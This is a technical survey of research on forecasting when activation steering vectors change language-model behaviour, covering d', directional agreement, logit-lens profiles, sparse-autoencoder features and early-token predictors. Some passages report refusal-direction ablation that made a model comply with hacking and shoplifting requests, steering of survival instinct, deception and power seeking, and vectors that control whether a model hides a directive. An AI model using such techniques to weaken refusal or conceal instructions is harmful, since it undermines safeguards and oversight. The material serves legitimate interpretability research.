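Braun tested both quantities on 36 question sets. Some concern safety, such as accepting correction, resisting shutdown, coordinating with other AIs and using social engineering to reach a goal. Others concern religion, politics or an interest in music. For each behaviour, Braun made a vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. In the standard format, each pair consisted of the same question with two different answers filled in.

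Behaviours whose examples agreed more, or separated better, had larger average effects and smaller anti-steerable fractions, and these rank correlations were all statistically significant. In the datasets that steered best, the differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector, while in the worst they were more than four times as long. If all the differences had the same length, agreement would equal the inverse of this ratio, so these figures correspond to agreement of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. The lengths varied by similar amounts relative to their average in every dataset, which suggests that the problem is inconsistent direction rather than inconsistent length.

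Braun then tried to improve the vectors by changing the training examples. The seven prompt types covered every combination of one or more of three elements: a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between prompt types, but if vectors from one prompt type steered a behaviour well, vectors from the others usually did too. The share of inputs that moved the wrong way ranged from 29 to 43 per cent across prompt types and from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

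Braun concludes that a single straight direction is a poor approximation to some behaviours, and that better examples cannot fix this. This is plausible, but the experiment used only layer 13, and a behaviour with no consistent direction there might have one at another layer. The earlier workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also allows that the examples may fail to bring out a consistent direction. Trained linear classifiers separated the two groups almost completely, even where the groups overlapped along the steering vector. That does not show that a better direction exists, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, even with randomly assigned labels.

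The prompt comparison also reveals a weakness in directional agreement. Adding an instruction made the differences agree much more closely, and ten pairs were then enough to give a stable vector for most behaviours, but steering did not improve. Every example with the behaviour now contained the same instruction, so the differences may have agreed partly because they reflected its wording. Researchers can use agreement to rank behaviours when all the examples have the same format, but not to choose the best format.

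### Is a longer vector just a larger dose?

Braun did not rescale the vectors to a common length. At strength 1, the vector (3, 0) pushes activations three times as far as (1, 0), so datasets with high agreement, which had longer vectors, were also steered more strongly. This alone may account for some of the correlation with effect size. It is less likely to explain the correlation with reversals, because lengthening a vector does not usually change the sign of its effect.

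The same concern applies to the broadest test of these ideas. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 multiple-choice datasets. Besides directional agreement, they tested a signal-to-noise ratio, which is a relative of d' that counts the spread in every direction instead of only along the vector:

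signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (total variance with + total variance without)

They compared the ratio with the slope of the dose-response line, using every combination of dataset and layer as a data point. The ordinary (straight-line) correlation was 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and the rank correlation was 0.62 to 0.79. Directional agreement predicted the slope about as well. Across all the models, the ratio's rank correlation with the slope was 0.72 after they removed average differences between layers and 0.56 after they removed average differences between datasets.

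Seven of the datasets came from SafetyBench, which asks models to pick the safe answer to questions on subjects such as offensive language, bias and physical health. The ordinary correlation on these datasets was 0.77 to 0.90. These results are less precise than the number of data points suggests, because there are only seven datasets, each contributing a point for every layer, and neighbouring layers are far from independent.

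Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial activations with a known direction hidden among other features. The ratio correlated with how well the average difference recovered that direction (rho = 0.91). This supports the intuition behind both predictors, but only for behaviours that have a single direction, because the artificial data assumed one.

### Choosing a layer

Anyone steering a model must choose a layer, usually by testing many. Calculating d' at every layer is easy because it requires only activations already collected to make the vector. *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, ICML 2026) used d' to pick layers in Gemma 2 9B for five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct, corrigibility and a preference for small immediate rewards. The fuller version, *Sweep Less, Steer More*, added Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.

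The full search covered 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 runs for each behaviour. Testing only the layer with the highest d' took five runs and gave a median of 83 per cent of the improvement available at the best layer. Testing the top three took 15 runs and gave 97 per cent. Some results fell well below these medians. In Llama, steering towards hallucination raised the share of matching answers from 0.36 to 0.48 at the layer with the highest d', to 0.66 at the best of the top three, and to 0.80 at the best layer overall.

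When the models wrote full answers, the result depended on which activations went into the vector:

| Activations used | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

These are again median shares of the best available improvement. The last token before the answer gave much higher d' values than the average over the answer, with maxima up to 29.3 compared with 6.9, but was less reliable for prediction. Those vectors came from pairs of prompts that differed only in a system instruction, so this looks like the same effect that Braun's instructions had on directional agreement.

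It is unclear how much better d' is than a simple rule for choosing a layer. In Llama and Qwen, the best layers for multiple-choice questions nearly all lay between 11 and 18, so always using a layer in the middle of that range might also work well. But *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the best region varied widely between concepts, and that steering was more likely to have a strong effect at layers with high directional agreement.

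A search becomes impractical if a developer wants to steer at several layers at once, since a model with 32 layers has more than 4 billion possible combinations. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, score each layer separately for discriminability and consistency, then steer at the most promising ones. They report better control than existing ways of choosing layers. *TopoSteer* (2026) describes their discriminability term as the variation between the groups divided by the total variation, along a single direction. With two groups of equal size, and ignoring how the method first rescales the activations, this is

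d'² / (d'² + 4),

so it puts layers in the same order as d'. A d' of 2 gives 0.5 and a d' of 4 gives 0.8. One limitation is that the scores come from the unsteered model. Once a vector changes layer 12, the activations that reach layer 16 are no longer the ones that produced layer 16's score.

There is still no consensus that a smaller spread is better. *TopoSteer* proposes a rival criterion and proves that, if two layers differ only in how widely the differences scatter around their average, it ranks them in the opposite order from LayerNavigator's discriminability term. Real layers differ in other ways too, and the two methods sometimes choose the same ones. (Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, predicts good layers from how directly a concept reaches the model's output, an approach the next section takes up.)

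### Checking single answers

Hundia and colleagues also tested whether the same geometry could show if steering had worked on a particular input. In the fuller version of the test, they steered the model, then ran its finished answer through the model again without steering. They checked whether the activation fell on the behaviour's side of the midpoint between the two training groups. This takes little compute, but it scores an existing answer rather than predicting whether steering will work.

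On multiple-choice questions, it worked very well for three behaviours and hardly at all for two. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, hallucination, corrigibility and the preference for immediate rewards scored 0.92 to 1.00, while survival instinct and sycophancy scored −0.07 to 0.30. Each behaviour's highest d' value was between 5 and 10 in the first group and between 1.7 and 2.5 in the second.

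For written answers, most scores were close to chance, and nearly all the high ones came from cases where every steered answer showed the behaviour, so there were no contrasting answers to distinguish. A high d' didn't help, as sycophancy vectors taken from the token before the answer scored between −0.06 and 0.13 despite maximum d' values of 14.3 to 20.8. Those vectors separate two instructions before the model has written anything, and finished answers with and without sycophancy may differ along another direction.

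### Fifty behaviours and no correlation

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports that the separation between a steering vector's training examples does not predict its effect. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, formatting habits, famous scientists, and forms of misalignment such as deception and power seeking. They built each vector from five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that discouraged it, each combined with 20 questions. GPT-4.1 scored the steered model's answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

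Across 50 behaviours, separation did not correlate significantly with average trait score (r = −0.045; rank correlation = −0.122). The 95 per cent confidence interval for r runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which is compatible with a weak positive relationship but not with one as strong as Bhattarai and Alhanai found. Bas and Novak conclude that developers cannot use simple vector statistics to choose steering strengths in advance.

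### Where the conflict comes from

One possible explanation is that Bas and Novak used the raw gap between the groups rather than d', which divides the gap by the spread. The worked example gave d' values of 4 and 1 for the same gap, so the two measures can rank behaviours differently. Noise also inflates the raw gap. If each pair's difference is a true difference of length 1 plus independent noise of typical length 10, the average of n pairs has a squared length of about 1 + 10²/n. Its length is then about 3.3 with ten pairs and 1.05 with a thousand. Bas and Novak also saw the gap shrink as they added examples, while steering improved.

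However, when Bhattarai and Alhanai compared the squared length of the vector with the full ratio on their persona datasets, the ratio was the better predictor in five of the six models, all but Qwen 3 4B. Dividing by the spread usually helps, but this comparison doesn't suggest that it turns a useless predictor into a strong one.

Bas and Novak may not have measured a gap between activations. They describe the separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples. Their regression slope of −0.055 and correlation of −0.045 imply that separations varied about 0.8 times as much between behaviours as the steered trait scores did, which would be natural if both were on the judge's 100-point scale. In that case, their result is not evidence about the geometry of activations.

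They also compared separation with the trait score after steering, rather than with the change that steering caused. Other studies in this section measured the change. If steering raises one trait from 80 to 85 and another from 10 to 60, the first has the higher final score even though steering raised the second far more. Steering also roughly halved the average scores for relevance and coherence compared with prompting, so some trait scores may reflect damaged text.

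The choice of behaviours could also affect the correlation. Steering produced average scores of 90.8 for personality traits, 71.3 for misalignment and 51.4 for public figures, while prompting the same model to imitate public figures gave 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. The training examples for a famous scientist might well be widely separated and still yield a vector that steers badly, which would hide any relationship among the other behaviours. Calculating the correlation separately within each category would test this.

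The format of the answers is probably another large part of the explanation. *Sweep Less, Steer More* used d' with both formats on the same models, which allows a rough comparison. For each behaviour, the table gives the range of the highest d' across the three models and the improvement at the best layer, averaged over the models. The written answers use vectors averaged over the answer. Improvements are measured from 0 to 1, but on a different scale for each format.

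| Behaviour | Multiple choice: d' | Multiple choice: improvement | Written: d' | Written: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards | 7.6–10.0 | 0.55 | 4.2–6.3 | 0.61 |
| Hallucination | 5.0–6.0 | 0.49 | 1.7–3.1 | 0.72 |
| Corrigibility | 5.0–6.0 | 0.40 | 1.6–3.4 | 0.42 |
| Sycophancy | 2.0–2.5 | 0.13 | 4.0–6.9 | 0.51 |
| Survival instinct | 1.7–1.9 | 0.27 | 1.2–2.6 | 0.45 |

On multiple-choice questions, the three behaviours with high d' improved more than the two with low d'. This pattern disappeared in written answers, where hallucination improved most despite its low d'. Five behaviours are too few for a firm conclusion, and some had little room to improve. But even with d' as the predictor instead of a raw gap, and the change in score as the outcome instead of the final score, the predictor failed to rank the behaviours in written answers.

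The null result is therefore weak evidence against d', and the positive results are mainly evidence about multiple-choice questions. A fair test would use Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours and calculate the raw gap, d' and directional agreement for each. It would then scale all the vectors to the same length and measure the change from the unsteered model in both formats.

### What a high or low value means in practice

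The best-supported use of d' is to compare layers for one behaviour and one kind of example. A developer can calculate d' at every layer, then test only the three layers with the highest values at several steering strengths.

A low d' at every layer is a reason to check for reversals and report the anti-steerable fraction, but steering can still work. Survival instinct never reached a d' of 2 on multiple-choice questions, yet steering raised the share of matching answers in Llama from 0.46 to 0.78. Trying another layer or collecting more pairs takes little effort. If directional agreement stays low with several hundred pairs, a single fixed vector may be unsuitable for the behavior.

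A high d' means that the examples differ consistently, but the difference may only be in the answer letter or the wording of an instruction. Rebuilding the vector from examples in another format and checking whether it still separates the original examples would help rule this out. No d' threshold applies across formats. A d' of 5 was associated with good results on multiple-choice questions, but values well above 10 did not ensure good results when measured at the token before a written answer.

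Several of the tested behaviours relate to safety, including corrigibility, survival instinct, deception and power seeking, but none of these studies measured whether a steered model refuses harmful requests. Much of the steering also pushed models toward unsafe behaviour. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, a developer would normally want to increase only one of the five behaviours, corrigibility.

Directional agreement and d' do not distinguish between strengthening a behaviour and weakening it. Swapping the two groups of examples reverses the vector but leaves both quantities unchanged, so a forecast based on either one is the same for both directions. That forecast must be wrong for one direction of Raj's refusal vectors, which could weaken refusal in written answers but not strengthen it.

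## Predicting an effect from how a direction reaches the output

A steering vector made from consistent examples may capture something that the model represents but does not use when generating text. A vector can change behaviour only by changing the model's token probabilities, so several researchers have tried to predict a vector's effect by working out which tokens its direction makes more likely.

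### The unembedding matrix and the logit lens

After the last layer, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It first normalises the final residual-stream vector h, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard length. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token:

logits = W_U · norm(h)

Each token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

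Suppose a model has no normalisation, only three tokens, and activations of two numbers. The rows of its output matrix are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "London" and (1, 1) for "the". If h = (1, 3), the logits are 2, 6 and 4, and "Paris" has a probability of 1.6 per cent. Adding the steering vector (2, −1) gives (3, 2), with logits of 6, 4 and 5, and "Paris" rises to 66.5 per cent. Multiplying the steering vector alone by the matrix gives 4, −2 and 1, which are the changes in the three logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, in their simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αm), where m measures how strongly the vector favours that token, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In this example, the factor for "Paris" is e⁴, or about 55.

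The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer as if it were the last, which is possible because all the layers share the residual stream. Applying it to an activation gives the model's top prediction at that layer. The lens also works on a steering vector, where it gives the tokens that the vector would promote if no later layer changed it.

The logit lens often produces nonsense in early layers. In an example from GPT-Neo 2.7B, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The paper proposes the tuned lens instead, which applies a trained correction for each layer before the unembedding matrix.

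### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa uses the logit lens to predict which concepts a difference-of-means vector can steer, and at which layers. This method, the Linear Accessibility Profile, computes three numbers for each layer ℓ by running the unsteered model on prompts with a known one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of".

Linear accuracy, A_lin(ℓ), is the share of prompts for which the correct token gets the highest score through the logit lens. Gemma 2 2B, the main model tested, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so random guessing would score almost zero.

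The probe gap compares this with what a small trained network can recover. The network f adjusts the activation to h + f(h) before the lens reads it, and A_mlp(ℓ) is the resulting accuracy:

Δ(ℓ) = A_mlp(ℓ) − A_lin(ℓ)

A large gap suggests that the answer is present in a form that the output cannot yet read.

Perturbation sensitivity measures how much the later layers amplify a small random change:

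λ(ℓ) = average of ‖logits(h + aε) − logits(h)‖ / a

Here ε is a random direction of length 1 and a is 1 per cent of the activation's length. Billa averages over ten random directions and treats a high value as a sign that steering will be unpredictable.

Linear accuracy says nothing directly about a steering vector, so the forecast needs an argument to connect them. If the lens reads one group of activations as "Paris" and another as "London", subtracting the second group's average from the first should give a vector that promotes "Paris" and suppresses "London". Writing C for the lens and d for the vector, Billa assumes that

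C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d),

so that the effect of steering depends on C(d). This approximation leaves out every layer between the intervention and the output, and treats the normalisation as linear, which it is not.

A demonstration on Gemma 2 2B fits the argument. Billa made a vector to turn "London" answers into "Paris" and added it at layer 22 of 26, where linear accuracy was above zero. The model then continued the prompt "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, where linear accuracy was zero, had no effect.

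### How well the profile forecasts

Billa first compared five mixed families of questions, on arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies. Linear accuracy did not significantly predict which families could be steered best (rho = 0.18). The families differed in prompt format and number of possible answers, which could hide a real relationship, so Billa built 25 controlled families. Each had two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and most had about 88 prompts per answer.

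In each of the five models tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the highest linear accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across the 24 controlled families with steering results. The steering effect was the rise in one answer's probability on prompts where the other answer was correct. None of these concepts was a safety behaviour.

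Families near zero on both measures account for part of this correlation. Among families with a linear accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.52 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma, the "plant or animal" family had a linear accuracy of 0.49 and a steering effect of 0.04, while "solid or liquid" had a lower accuracy (0.21) but a larger effect (0.15). In Pythia and Gemma, a linear accuracy near zero is a useful warning that steering may have little effect, but the order of the higher accuracies is not very informative.

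Linear accuracy also depends on whether the model can answer the question. Across the five mixed families, linear accuracy was 0.47 to 0.95 on prompts that Gemma answered correctly and at most 0.17 on the rest. Measuring the model's accuracy without steering might therefore predict how well steering works almost as well as the lens does. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 between a model's unsteered accuracy on a task and how well steering worked. Testing both predictors on the same families would show what the lens adds.

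The evidence for using linear accuracy to choose a layer is weaker once depth is taken into account. Across Gemma's layers, linear accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with the steering effect in each mixed family, but both tend to rise with depth. After controlling for layer number, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was 0.37 and no longer significant. Always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved 79 to 100 per cent of the best possible effect. Choosing the layer with the highest linear accuracy achieved at least 99.6 per cent, but only if the final layer was excluded. When the final layer was included, this method chose it for geography, even though steering there had almost no effect.

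Perturbation sensitivity was the stronger predictor in three of the five families, with rank correlations of −0.83 to −0.99. But noise added at a late layer has fewer layers to pass through, so sensitivity may largely be another measure of depth.

One comparison favours the lens over ordinary classifiers. A classifier trained on the activations told the groups apart with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best.

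### Three regimes and a refusal example

Billa combines the two accuracies into three regimes:

| A_mlp | A_lin | Interpretation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model does not yet represent the concept | No steering method works |
| High | Low | The concept is present, but the output cannot read it | Difference-of-means steering fails, but other methods may work |
| High | High | The concept is aligned with the output | Difference-of-means steering works |

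As a rule of thumb, a peak linear accuracy below 0.05 forecasts failure and one above 0.1 forecasts success.

The middle row has the least support, because the trained network may learn answers that the model does not represent. On geography prompts, the network reached perfect accuracy, although Gemma answered only 60 per cent of them correctly. On sequence prompts, it passed 50 per cent accuracy at layer 1, perhaps because it had learned from its training prompts that Thursday follows Wednesday. Billa suggests amplifying sparse autoencoder features as a nonlinear method for this regime. But amplifying a feature also adds a fixed direction to the activation, so the method could succeed only by using a better direction.

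Billa tested one safety behaviour, refusal, in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. Refusal has no single correct token, so Billa replaced linear accuracy with separability, which is how accurately the refusal direction separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Across the eight layers steered, the correlation between separability and the effect of steering was 0.945. Subtracting the direction at layer 13, where separability was perfect, made the model comply with requests about hacking and shoplifting. Subtracting it at layer 0, where separability was 65 per cent, did not change the answers.

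This example does not test the logit lens, because separability is closer to d', the measure of how far apart two groups of training examples lie. The classifier experiment had already shown that a model can separate two groups at layers where steering fails. Separability and the steering effect also both rose with depth, so other quantities that rise with depth would have correlated with the effect over those eight layers too.

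### Vectors that work where the lens reads nothing

Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens could not decode the answer, but steering sometimes succeeded there. The experiment used function vectors, which are difference-of-means vectors that represent a task rather than an answer. The antonym vector, for example, is the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that contain worked examples of antonyms and on plain prompts. Adding it to the model's activations on a new prompt should make the model give the antonym of the word in that prompt.

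Nadaf tested 12 harmless tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked although the correct token was almost never among the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens at any layer. In three others, the correct token was among those ten tokens but steering failed. Some vectors steered with more than 90 per cent accuracy, yet applying the lens to the vectors themselves produced incoherent lists of tokens. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32, so a rule based on linear accuracy would have rejected the best layers for steering.

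The two sets of results are compatible if the vectors do different jobs. A vector for "Paris" already contains the answer and needs to reach the output more or less intact. For "give the antonym", the right answer depends on the prompt, so the vector has to be added early enough for later layers to act on it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) adds evidence that later layers convert what they receive. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors trained to improve reasoning caused similar shifts at the end of the network when they were added at most layers, but a vector added at the last layer caused a different shift. Reading an early vector through the unembedding matrix misses that conversion.

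### Features that detect and features that produce

Researchers can also steer with directions from a sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths a, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Each feature has a direction in the decoder matrix W_dec, and amplifying the feature adds more of that direction to the residual stream. Researchers usually name features after the texts that activate them most. The name describes what the encoder detects, but the effect of steering depends on how the decoder direction changes the later layers.

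A feature can correlate perfectly with an output without causing it. Suppose an activation has two numbers that are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly promote certain tokens. They read each feature's decoder direction through the logit lens and keep the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. The score is the change in

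(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the best-ranked token. It takes one run of the steered model, so it is a forecast based on a very small trial.

Among 100 features scored at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of the network tended to be input features and those in the last third output features. Few had both a high input score and a high output score. A layer 8 feature that detected the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

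Discarding features with an output score below 0.1 improved scores on AxBench, where the maximum is 2. In Gemma 2 9B, the average rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but that is relative to AxBench's published scores, which are lower than these unfiltered averages. Prompting scored about 1.07. The comparison with other methods also favours the filtered features, because discarding a feature removes its concept from the average.

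Detection can still be a good guide if researchers label features carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users had given their forum posts, such as "baseball", and found that adding the output score helped only modestly. A feature that is active throughout a post about baseball may represent the topic, while the "primary" feature responds to one word. But labels can also mislead. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) amplified features that were most active on disclaimers about being an AI. Qwen3 1.7B switched to a contemplative voice, and Gemma 2 2B began to write as "we".

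### Following a direction through the later layers

Unlike the logit lens, the gradient of an output with respect to an activation, rather than the weights, accounts for the later layers. For a small edit, the predicted effect is the dot product of the edit and this gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt to compute.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as factual recall and simple arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9 per cent of the time. As the gradient predicted, removing the feature that a standard importance test ranked first barely changed this rate, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 per cent.

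For features whose removal had some effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Predictions from the correlation between a feature's activity and the output were right in only 17 to 35 per cent. They were worse than guessing because the correlation used only the last token, where many features never fired, and the resulting predictions of no change counted as wrong.

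The gradient is less accurate for larger edits. It nearly always predicted the correct direction of the effect when a feature was amplified by its largest observed activation. At five times that amount, the actual effect of most features differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. The output score is less reliable for small edits because it measures the effect of a deliberately large amplification on a single prompt.

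### Crowded directions and the strength refusal needs

Predicting the strength needed to steer a model may not require running it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this strength from the decoder matrix alone, with refusal as the target behaviour. For each feature, they recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by at least 10 percentage points. They then compared this strength with how crowded the feature's direction was, measured as its average cosine similarity with its 50 nearest neighbours in the decoder.

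Features in crowded regions generally needed less strength:

| Model and layer | Features | Correlation with strength needed (rho) | Classification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.288 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.512 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.546 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.327 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.188 | 0.65 |

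The classification score is the chance of correctly telling which of two features needs a strength of 3 or less when the other needs more. Guessing would score 0.5. The table leaves out features that never reached the threshold, which made up 46 per cent of the features at layer 36 of the 9B model.

Khan and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between neighbouring features, since amplifying one feature also partly adds the directions close to it. When the neighbours also promote refusal, they help reach the threshold. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of other features. This suggests that crowding helps only when the neighbours promote the target behaviour. The researchers tested only features they had selected for responding to harmful prompts. A feature's own cosine with the refusal direction might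 be a simpler predictor.

The forecast would save little work. In Gemma 2 2B at layer 20, 87 of the 88 features needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5, so testing those three values would cover those 87. Crowding predicted the order of the features by required strength, but explained almost none of the variation in the exact strength. In Qwen3 8B, it did not predict even the order among the features that responded, and across all the features tested, the crowded ones needed more strength.

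Co-activation, which measures whether features tend to be active at the same time, did not reliably predict effects. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 59 of the 75 features were never active on the 99 reference prompts, so their co-activation was exactly zero. The apparent relationship across all 75 features was not significant among the other 16. A larger set of texts might give a different result.

Features that are easier to steer may also cause more side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) found that in GPT-2 small, steering a more crowded feature disturbed more of the other features downstream (rho = 0.466). In Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor of this disturbance was the overall size of a feature's projection onto the output (rho = 0.464).

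### Long answers and honesty

The strongest of these forecasts concern the next token, but a long answer contains hundreds of tokens. Each token that steering changes becomes part of the input for later tokens, so a small initial shift can grow or fade. Billa suggests measuring linear accuracy at every step of the answer, using only the first token, or adding up the probabilities of all tokens that fit the concept, but leaves systematic tests to future work.

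Even refusal is hard to capture with a list of tokens, although it often begins with a stock phrase. Khan and colleagues used a keyword scorer that found only 57.5 per cent of the refusals in a sample that another judge had checked.

The effect of an honesty vector is even harder to predict this way, because the honest answer may be "yes" to one question and "no" to the next. A vector that promotes either word would make the model more honest on some questions and less honest on others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes features tied to a piece of information, such as Paris, from features tied to a function. Honesty seems closer to a function, like Nadaf's antonym vectors, and the lens could not decode vectors of that kind.

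*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) applied the lens to two vectors that affect whether a model hides an instruction. From about layer 30 onwards, both pointed to tokens about the system prompt and strictly following instructions, not to the goal the model was hiding. At earlier layers the tokens made no sense. Steering in the opposite direction supported this reading, but a list of tokens gives no estimate of how often the model will disclose the instruction when asked.

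## Predicting the outcome from the first generated tokens

A forecaster can run the steered model for a few tokens and use them to predict how the whole answer will turn out. These tokens give some evidence of how the later layers process the steering direction, which the forecaster would have to guess after only projecting the direction through the unembedding matrix. This method takes more computation than a predictor calculated before any steering, but much less than finishing the answer and having a judge score it.

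Fan and colleagues built a large test of this idea. They classify steered answers as under-steered, successful or over-steered, a scheme similar to one in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025). If a vector is meant to add emojis to an answer about machine learning, an under-steered answer explains machine learning without emojis, a successful one explains it with emojis, and an over-steered one is a string of emojis that explains nothing. Under-steering calls for more steering strength and over-steering for less.

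### The ASTEER dataset

Fan and colleagues steered Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B towards 150 concepts, using the same 50 everyday prompts for each. The concepts were formats, styles, topics and personas, not safety behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. For each concept, they tested a difference-of-means vector at 45 strengths and a vector from a trained linear classifier at 18. That gives about 1.42 million answers (150 concepts × 50 prompts × 63 strengths × 3 models). They then excluded prompt-concept pairs where the unsteered answer already showed the concept.

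As steering strength increased, under-steering became steadily less common and over-steering steadily more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the model straight from under-steering to over-steering.

| Model | Vector | All concepts | Surface features | Discourse style | Persona, topic and framing |
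|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Difference of means | 18.7% | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Classifier | 10.7% | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means | 22.2% | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Classifier | 23.2% | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of means | 16.1% | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Classifier | 18.4% | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

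These success rates look low partly because they average over every strength tested, including many that were too weak or too strong. They do not measure the chance of success at a well-chosen strength, and testing a different set of strengths would have changed them.

Steering succeeded about half as often for surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, as for the more abstract concepts. Fan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors capture surface features less well, but stricter pass conditions could also explain some of the gap. For example, an answer with four bullet points fails the surface concept "exactly 3 bullet points", while one brief reference to music is enough to pass the abstract concept "mentions music".

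GPT-5-nano assigned all the labels. To check them, three people labelled 600 of the answers, and their agreement with GPT-5-nano was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5-nano's agreement with GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was 0.74. Both scores are good for a judge, though spotting emojis or a formal tone is easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful.

### How SteerBoost makes a forecast

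The predictor, SteerBoost, needs two passes through the model. In the first, the steered model generates six tokens. In the second, the unsteered model processes the prompt and the same tokens. Because the text is identical, any difference in activations between the passes comes from the steering vector. SteerBoost compares the activations at the first, second, fourth and sixth tokens, and at seven layers, ranging from the layer where the vector is applied to 15 layers later.

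It calculates four geometric features at each of these 28 positions. Suppose the steering direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and, a few layers after the intervention, the unsteered activation is h = (2, 2, 3) and the steered one is h̃ = (4, 3, 5). The change is then (2, 1, 2).

| Feature | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the steered activation points along v | cos(h̃, v) | 0.68 |
| How far steering moved the activation | ‖h̃ − h‖ | 3 |
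| How much of its original direction the activation kept | cos(h̃, h) | 0.99 |
| How closely the change itself points along v | cos(h̃ − h, v) | 0.67 |

At the layer where the vector is added, the change is exactly αv, so its cosine with v is always 1. A lower cosine at a later layer means that the layers in between have changed its direction.

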